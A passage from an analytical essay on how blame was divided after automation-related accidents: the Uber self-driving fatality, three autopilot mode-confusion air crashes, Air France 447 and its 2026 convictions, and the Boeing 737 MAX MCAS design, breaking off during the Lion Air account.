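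Prosecutors dealt with Uber first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with the company, so it referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied in a letter of 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is hard to assess the decision or to tell whether she thought Uber's management was careless but not criminal. She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County. She wrote that the crash video was probably misleading and recommended that an expert establish what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and when.

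The NTSB published its criticisms of Uber more than eight months after that letter. Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reverses the order and reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after the NTSB had found that Vasquez's inattention was the primary cause. Readers could easily conclude that the board had cleared the company.

Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article that questions whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly when an automated car endangers someone. But the case against Vasquez was mainly about the seconds before the emergency, when she was not watching. Her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued in an 83-page motion, Phoenix New Times reported, that the jurors should have heard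 about the NTSB's concerns over Uber and about a whistleblower who had described unsafe practices at the company to a Tempe detective.

On 28 July 2023, before the case went to trial, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told him that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. This was not quite accurate, because Uber had also given Vasquez the second operator's work. But watching the road was her main duty, and nothing on the tablet had needed her attention since she last used it. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that a crash had been "not a question of if but when" with only one employee in the car, and that Uber should share the blame.

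Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore left open whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, and no jury had to decide which phone Vasquez was looking at. Her probation was due to end in July 2026, and if she completed it successfully, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

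## Three airliner crashes in which pilots misunderstood the automation

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who was not watching the road, the pilots in these three crashes were busy flying but misunderstood what the aircraft's automatic systems were doing. An Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, and an Asiana Airlines Boeing struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. Each time, investigators criticised the crew, but also the design of the automation or the way the manufacturer had explained it.

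### How pilots lose track of a mode

An autopilot has several modes, which determine what it controls and how it treats the numbers a pilot enters. For example, it holds a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that a mode error needs both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action means different things in different modes.

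Early cockpit automation had few modes, showed the current one in a single place and changed it only on a pilot's command. Designers later added modes to suit different circumstances, until pilots had at least five ways to change altitude. Labels on several displays showed which modes were active. The automation could also change modes without a command, for instance when the aircraft reached a chosen altitude. A pilot who does not expect a change has little reason to check the labels for one.

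Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990. It was in "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and keeps up speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode directly, but the autopilot also switched to it if they entered a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. The pilot apparently did not realise he was that close to it. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

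Sarter and Woods also tested 20 working airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 13 did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, was controlling thrust. Only four managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those said he was just trying to follow standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the modes correctly afterwards but had not applied that knowledge in time. The researchers had filled the flight with events meant to expose misunderstandings, so the results do not show how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights. But so many made mistakes that individual carelessness is a poor explanation.

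### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew changed their planned approach at short notice when the controller warned them of a delay. The controller's radar guidance then left the aircraft to one side of the correct track. While the pilots were correcting this and preparing to land, they started their descent in the right place but descended far too fast. About 45 seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

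The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how he could have entered something else. The angle and the vertical speed shared one knob and one display window, and a button switched between the two modes. In angle mode, the window would have shown "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, it showed hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A label near the number indicated the mode.

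The correct rate of descent depends on the aircraft's speed. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet over the ground each minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the aircraft should descend at about 14,200 × 0.058, or 820 feet per minute.

| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent at 140 knots | About 820 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
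| Angle of descent at 140 knots | 3.3 degrees | About 13 degrees |

At that speed, the wrong mode makes the descent about four times as steep as intended. The Air Inter aircraft was flying faster, so its path was shallower. It lost about 2,380 feet over roughly 2.8 nautical miles, an average angle of about 8 degrees. On the planned path, it would have passed about 1,400 feet above the place where it crashed.

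The French Commission of Investigation wrote in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) that it did not aim to apportion blame. It thought the crew had probably confused the modes or entered the wrong value, but it could not prove this. Some months after the crash, faults were discovered in the same control panel on A320s, so the commission could not rule out a faulty button or a corrupted number, though it considered this highly unlikely.

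The crew failed to notice the rate of descent, whatever had set it. The commission listed several reasons, in no order of priority, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. The pilots made few cross-checks, omitted required announcements and hardly spoke to each other. The displays were adequate for normal flight but gave too little warning to pilots who already had the wrong idea of what the aircraft was doing. The commission also wrote that the design of the autopilot control seemed "by its very nature" to make mix-ups more likely and might have contributed to the crash.

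Air Inter had paired two pilots who had never met and who had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320. The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit terrain. Worldwide, about 95% of the airliners required by international standards to carry this system had it. But French officials had tested an early version in the 1970s, found too many false alarms and decided to recommend it rather than require it. Air Inter had taken part in the trials. It had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not installed it. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that the alarm would have prevented the crash.

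Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in full, so the same entry would appear as "-3300". This made the modes easier to tell apart without relying on crews to be more careful. Both pilots had died, so neither could stand trial. In 2006 a criminal court in Colmar acquitted six people from Airbus, Air Inter, the aviation authority and air traffic control.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. In a go-around, a crew abandons the landing and climbs away under high power. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its approach path, so the first officer pushed the control column forward to return to it. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode.

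The pilot and the autopilot were now working against each other. The control column moved the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached. As the first officer pushed the column forward to lower the nose, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further to raise it. Once he stopped pushing, the elevators no longer counteracted the stabiliser. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

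The captain at Nagoya had noticed the go-around mode and repeatedly told the first officer to disengage it, so this was not simply a case of mode confusion. The abstract of *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, distinguishes misidentifying a mode from failing to understand how it behaves. The Nagoya crew's problem was closer to the second.

A German computing research group makes the case against the crew in *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*. The aircraft's manual explicitly required pilots to disconnect the autopilot in this situation, but the crew took 40 seconds to do so after noticing the mode. However, the encyclopaedia article *China Airlines Flight 140* notes that one of the pilots had trained on a configuration in which pushing the column overrode the autopilot. Pushing the column also overrode the autopilot on the Boeing 747, which he had flown for most of his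 career. Pushing harder was therefore reasonable, at least at first.

Airbus already knew the autopilot could cause this kind of trouble, because other A300-600Rs had gone out of trim in earlier incidents. A software modification available from September 1993 would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in go-around mode. China Airlines judged the modification not urgent and had not installed it on the aircraft by the time of the crash seven months later. The airline was responsible for the delay, but Airbus had only recommended the modification, which left each airline to judge how dangerous the original design was.

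According to FlightGlobal's report *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*, Japanese investigators of the crash cited deficiencies in the design of the flight-control computer system as well as pilot error and China Airlines' poor training. In 2003, a Japanese court ordered China Airlines to pay damages but rejected the claims against Airbus.

### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco slightly too high. The radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, but the runway was clearly visible, as AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported from the NTSB's hearing. During the descent, the aircraft began an unexpected climb, which the pilot flying tried to stop by pulling the thrust levers back to idle.

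This put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them. In some other modes, the 777's autothrottle adds power by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in hold mode. The aircraft sank below the correct path, lost speed and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. All three pilots in the cockpit later told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the approach speed.

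The NTSB put four failings by the crew in its probable cause:

- They mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot flying unintentionally deactivated the automatic control of airspeed.
- They did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
- They were slow to abandon the landing after they knew that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor. It found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". It also criticised the crew's nonstandard communication about the automation.

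Boeing and Asiana had each urged the board to emphasise the other's part in the crash. Boeing argued that the aircraft had worked as designed and that the crew had failed to monitor their speed and descent. Asiana accepted that the crew had let the speed fall, but said they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to prevent this. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the board's decision, the airline also argued that the autothrottle should have maintained the proper speed in hold mode.

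Boeing's argument fits a pattern that Woods and Richard Cook describe in *Perspectives on Human Error*, in which organisations attribute failures to erratic individuals in systems that otherwise worked as designed. They cite accidents with cockpit automation as an example. But a system can work as designed and still mislead its users. Board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, said at the hearing that the 777's autothrottle had confused other pilots too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). AIN's *Asiana 214* reported that some of Asiana's own instructors did not understand the autothrottle well either. In Boeing's favour, airlines had flown 777s with automatic throttles for 18 years.

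The NTSB listed the mode error as part of the probable cause, and the conditions that made the error likely as contributing factors. It made a similar ranking in the Uber case, where it placed the safety driver's inattention above the company's failure to guard against it. The ranking is easier to defend in this crash, because even a pilot who knew nothing about hold mode could have managed the descent, watched the airspeed and abandoned the landing sooner.

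The Los Angeles Times headline "Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash" left out the NTSB's finding that the pilot had done this unintentionally, so readers could have thought the crew deliberately turned off a safety device. The NTSB addressed 15 of its 27 recommendations to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. The rest concerned firefighting and the airport.

### The 1996 and 2013 studies

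The Nagoya crash prompted the FAA to study the problem across the industry, using a human factors team that included specialists from NASA and the European authorities. In *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team reported that such problems were not confined to any one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. Pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved, as the aviation journalist David Learmount reported at the time. They also disagreed about which modes suited a given phase of flight, and about whether to switch the automation off when something unusual happened.

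The team criticised training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. Its 51 recommendations included a call for regulators to check new flight decks for features that induce errors. According to Learmount, the team expected resistance because the industry was under economic pressure not to make safety changes that had no strong link to an accident, and it warned that more accidents could follow if nobody acted soon. The modification that China Airlines had put off lacked such a link, since the earlier incidents had not ended in a crash.

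A second major review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), appeared two months after the San Francisco crash. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint government and industry group, had examined accidents, incidents and normal flights, and had interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. It made 29 findings and 18 recommendations, and found that pilots were still confusing autopilot modes and that some relied too much on the automation. A summary under the same title also mentions the complexity of the systems and concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skills.

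Both studies found weaknesses in pilots as well as in the equipment, so they give little support to blaming only one. They suggest that replacing an individual crew would not remove the problem, because pilots at many airlines had the same gaps in their knowledge.

Manufacturers have continued to find hazards in how modes interact. In *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion*, Airbus describes two later cases in which an autopilot changed mode after a go-around and reused an old vertical speed setting. The autopilot then pitched the nose down while the engines were at high thrust. Airbus advised crews on how to prevent and detect this, and began changing the system.

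### The case for holding the crews responsible

The instruments showed the aircraft's height and speed throughout all three approaches. In the Air Inter cockpit, they also showed a steep rate of descent, a lowered nose and a rising airspeed. The pilots did not make a required check of height against distance, which would have revealed the mistake. A pilot can see that the aircraft is too low without understanding every mode, and airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses.

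Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, made this argument after the San Francisco crash. He said that automation had made aviation safer but that "the human must be the boss", AOPA reported. If airlines excused every crew that misunderstood a mode, pilots would have less reason to learn the system or to check what it was doing. Hart also said that good design should be reliable and minimise "surprises and uncertainties", according to the press release reproduced in *A Life Aloft* (2014).

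However, a pilot can overlook a number in plain view. The Air Inter pilots were concentrating on their sideways position, and the descent lasted less than a minute. After about 30 seconds the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent, but nothing suggests that he grasped how fast they were losing height. He had the right instruments and can fairly be criticised for not using them, but he had very little time and no alarm.

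The case against the Asiana crew is stronger. They could see the runway, and they knew the aircraft was too low and slow before they tried to abandon the landing. The Nagoya crew also knew something was wrong, but they were trying to correct it with a method that had worked on other aircraft.

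## Air France 447: from pilot error to the conviction of Airbus and Air France

Unlike the pilots at Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost their airspeed displays. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when the displays failed for up to a minute, at night over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. In 2012 French investigators reported that the crew had made a series of errors, and attributed them partly to the cockpit displays and the pilots' training. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter.

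### From the frozen sensors to the sea

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident bureau, gives the time of flight 447's stall to the second, using data from recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

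The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2 a.m. (UTC), with two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on the aircraft type, while his colleague had 4,479.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to a form of "alternate law", in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly.

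Both pilots noticed that the speed readings had gone, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The pilot who was not flying read out fault messages, saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, and this time sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three airspeed displays were working again and showed 185 knots. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

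The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was soon dropping at 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The computers rejected any angle-of-attack reading taken when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without a valid reading the warning could not sound. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped again.

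The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All three pilots died without identifying the stall.

### How the BEA explained the crew's errors

Although this was a safety investigation, five of the six events that the BEA's report lists as leading to the crash are things the crew did or failed to do. The exception is the first, the disagreement between the airspeed readings. The BEA then listed factors that could explain these events, and many of them were beyond the crew's control. Anyone who read only the list of events would conclude that the pilots had caused the crash.

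Air France 447's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the displays showed no message identifying the problem. Instead, the screen that lists faults showed a rapid series of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led a pilot to fear flying too fast and raise the nose.

The flight director, which displays crossbars that guide the pilot in pointing the aircraft, probably misled the pilot as well. The bars vanished and reappeared several times, and shortly before the long stall warning they came back in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never called out the change of mode. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow the bars. An altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and the noise may have kept the crew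 from identifying that warning.

The pilots' training also had gaps. Both co-pilots had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise included no fault messages. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, and they were expecting the stall warning. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the normal angle of attack is very close to the angle at which the aircraft stalls.

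The BEA also compared the crew with others who had lost airspeed readings while cruising. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. In these respects, the crew of flight 447 behaved much like the others.

However, the other crews had not strayed far from their flight path. The BEA found the first sharp pull on the stick fairly easy to understand as a reaction to surprise, but wrote that "the same is not true for the persistence of this input". It suggested several explanations, including stress and a wish to climb into clear sky, but could not choose between them. That persistence is the strongest evidence against the pilot flying, because pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours of training, and he kept raising the nose while a synthetic voice repeated "stall".

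The BEA made 41 recommendations. It asked regulators to require regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. It also concluded that the industry's safety model was too optimistic in assuming that a surprised crew would first control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure.

### How reporters and Elish read the report

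News articles about the report emphasised different failures. Flying's *the final chapter* began its summary with the crew's failure to recognise the problem and their inappropriate control inputs. The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* carried a headline about sensors that "left pilots helpless", and reported that the flight director was broken. The BEA questioned the flight director's design, which let the crossbars reappear without any action by the crew, but did not describe the device as broken.

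AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) erred in the other direction by overstating the evidence that the pilot had followed the flight director. The flight recorder had not stored the position of the flight director's crossbars, so investigators had to reconstruct it and could only infer that the pilot had followed them.

Elish argues that the pilots became a moral crumple zone. She says American news outlets concentrated on the crew, and quotes a CNN report that the pilots "did not know how to react". CNN mentioned only in the second half of the report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the probes. But CNN took its description of the crew's "total loss of cognitive control" almost word for word from the BEA, so the emphasis on the crew came partly from the investigators. CNN also published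 its report after a three-year investigation, which does not fit Elish's expectation that moral crumple zones form mainly in the first days after an accident.

Elish's argument about how the industry prepared pilots is more convincing. She quotes a 1986 article in which an expert promised that the computers of the Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Pilots who rely on such systems get little practice in flying by hand, but they must take over without warning when the systems fail. Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. The BEA's evidence broadly supports her. Both pilots realised within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speed readings, but nothing on the displays directed them to the right procedure.

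### Acquittal and conviction

French judges took much longer to decide whether the companies had committed a crime. The investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019. In May 2021 the appeal court's investigating chamber sent it to trial, and on 17 April 2023 a criminal court acquitted both companies. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), an AFP report, explains that the court found carelessness and negligence and held the companies liable in civil law, but did not find the certain causal link between their conduct and the crash that a criminal conviction required.

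Prosecutors appealed ten days later. The second trial ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, and on 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to its summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). That sum is trivial for companies of their size, so the conviction mattered mainly for their reputations and to the victims' families.

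The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. The judges classed each as negligence that contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. None of the six was a defect in the probes, which exceeded the certification standards. The companies had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the first aircraft received the new one on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

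The first fault was the choice of messages on the cockpit screen. The court held that a general message explaining the failure, shown within seconds, would have let the crew respond correctly. It thought Airbus should have added such a message after the first incidents in which all three probes failed. The BEA's findings support this well, because the computers had already detected the problem that the pilots were trying to identify.

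Airbus's second fault was not introducing a stall-recovery procedure before the accident. The court said this procedure would have let the crew react properly, and that according to experts the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. This causal link seems weaker. A recovery procedure helps only pilots who know they are stalling, and this crew never realised it. They had also noticed the unreliable airspeed but failed to call for the existing procedure for it. Unlike the experts, the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover when the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, shortly after the captain returned.

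The third fault was that Airbus kept the loss of airspeed readings in the "major" category instead of the more serious "hazardous" one. The "major" rating was reasonable only if pilots could be relied on to keep control, recognise the failure and manage it, and the BEA found that this accident did not support those assumptions. The court held that the lower rating had prevented the grounding of the aircraft and had stopped the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) from ordering changes to procedures and training. In Airbus's favour, EASA had done its own review of the icing incidents. According to the BEA, EASA confirmed the severity of the failure and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

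Finally, the court found that Airbus had failed to inform the airlines properly. Airbus had the means to warn them about the icing incidents, but its "silences" and delays held back decisions about training.

The court's first finding against Air France was that its training was missing or unsuitable for what the crew faced. The airline's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but reading about the narrow margins at that height is very different from handling an aircraft within them. An internal Air France safety report had already found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

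The court also found that Air France had mishandled reports of probe icing from several of its crews in 2008 and 2009, and had not given other pilots the information they needed. The BEA had found that Airbus, the airline and the authorities exchanged technical information about the incidents but concentrated on improving the probes. Because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far, they did not notice that crews were not using it.

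### Whether the pilots broke the causal chain

The defence argued that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, and that these errors broke any causal link to the companies. The appeal court replied that its findings against Airbus ruled this argument out from the start. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the 2023 court had ignored the chain of causes that the pilots' actions were part of. The appeal court found that the companies' faults had built up over time and left the crew without the knowledge to handle an extremely complex failure. It held that the pilots' mistakes resulted from those faults and so could not excuse them.

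This reasoning is sound, because if an airline fails to teach a skill and a pilot then lacks it, his mistake is evidence of the airline's fault. But Madec also said that the crew had done everything they could and that "nothing" could be held against them, although the court did not exclude piloting errors. The court did not need to clear the pilots to convict the companies, because a careless pilot and a careless employer can both contribute to the same death. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the BEA's difficulty in explaining why the pilot kept pulling back.

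DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That phrase is not in the court's published list of faults. Taken literally, it would mean that neither EASA nor the crew was responsible.

The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, welcomed the conviction and said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to "an isolated human error". DW's article on the conviction still repeated an explanation that focuses on the crew, the theory that co-pilots are often reluctant to contradict their superiors. This theory does little to explain flight 447, because the captain was resting when the two co-pilots lost control, and the one who was not flying had told his colleague to descend.

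### The appeals to the Cour de cassation

Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutors' submissions. Its lawyer said the decision had nothing to do with justice, law or safety. The objection about the prosecutors is incomplete, because they opposed a conviction at the first trial but asked for one on appeal, as TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447* notes. The fines matched their request, according to Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation*.

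Air France also said it would appeal, and pointed out that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, reviews questions of law and does not rehear the evidence, so it is more likely to examine whether the appeal court applied the right test of causation than whether a better on-screen message would have saved the aircraft. No ruling had been reported by the autumn of 2026, and the convictions were not final.

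## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: foreign pilots or flight-control software

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, a faulty sensor made software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it, whereas on Air France 447 frozen sensors had made the automation switch off and leave the flying to the pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Boeing's early statements, a senior congressman and a widely read magazine article emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia put more weight on the software and on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond if it failed.

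### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during the design that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. MCAS operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS also kept the MAX's handling so close to that of earlier 737s that their pilots needed no simulator training to fly it, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash.

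The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single bad sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop it and raise the nose with a trim switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switch. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, because it would have prevented MCAS from working as intended.

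As a last resort, the pilots could disconnect the electric trim motor with a pair of cutout switches, but they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. An existing emergency procedure used these switches for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving without a command. An MCAS failure looked different from a typical runaway because the movement stopped whenever the pilots used the trim switch and started again later.

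Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, after flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to the end of its travel. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change but did not update its safety assessment of the stabiliser, and KNKT thought the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known.

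In the same month, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences between models. It argued that the software worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed. KNKT found that Boeing and the FAA had not discussed the kind of failure that occurred on the Lion Air flight.

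### Four seconds or ten

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the second of four grades of severity, because it assumed pilots would quickly notice and correct it. A "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one, the next grade up, only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated from the MAX fleet's record that its sensors had failed about once in a million hours, which met the first standard but not the second. This estimate was based on a single failure, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Still, it shows that only Boeing's expectation that pilots would make up for a sensor's faults allowed it to justify using one sensor.

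KNKT reported that MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. Multiplying this rate by the pilot's delay in responding gives the nose-down trim the pilot must undo, up to the limit for one activation.

| Delay before the pilot corrects the trim | Movement with the original 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.81 degrees |
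| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the higher limit, a pilot who takes 10 seconds to react has more than twice as much to undo as one who takes four. The original version, moving the stabiliser at the same rate, would have stopped after 2.2 seconds, so both pilots would have had the same amount to undo. The size of the limits alone does not determine which was more dangerous, because a small stabiliser movement has a larger effect at high speed, and Boeing had considered the high-speed case more severe. But after the change, the outcome at low speed depended much more on how fast pilots reacted.

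Boeing had some evidence that they might be slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation. The pilot called the condition "catastrophic", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. (KNKT gives the assumption as three seconds. The extra second may be the time allowed for noticing the problem.)

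Test pilots usually know an aircraft better than airline pilots do, so the result was a reason to run more tests, even though one session with one pilot does not establish how long most pilots would take. Boeing changed neither the design nor the training in response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA or its customers about the result, but called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", Business Jet Traveler reported.

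The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) identified a different weakness in Boeing's tests. Boeing had made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this. A faulty sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing's test pilots therefore did not have to deal with several problems at once and work out which mattered most, as the airline crews did.

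The board made seven recommendations, all to the FAA:

- It should require Boeing to reassess the MAX with every alert that might accompany a failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
- It should require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners.
- It should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- It should develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write them into its certification rules.
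- It should set design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and then require airliners to have them.

The fourth and fifth items each cover two recommendations. The NTSB neither faulted nor cleared the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

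### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

The plane that crashed as flight 610 had nearly the same emergency the day before. On 28 October 2018, after several faulty readings, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker activated just after take-off. The engineer had told him about the new sensor. He compared the displays, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling off duty in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used the cutout switches, after three minutes and 40 seconds in which MCAS had activated 12 times.

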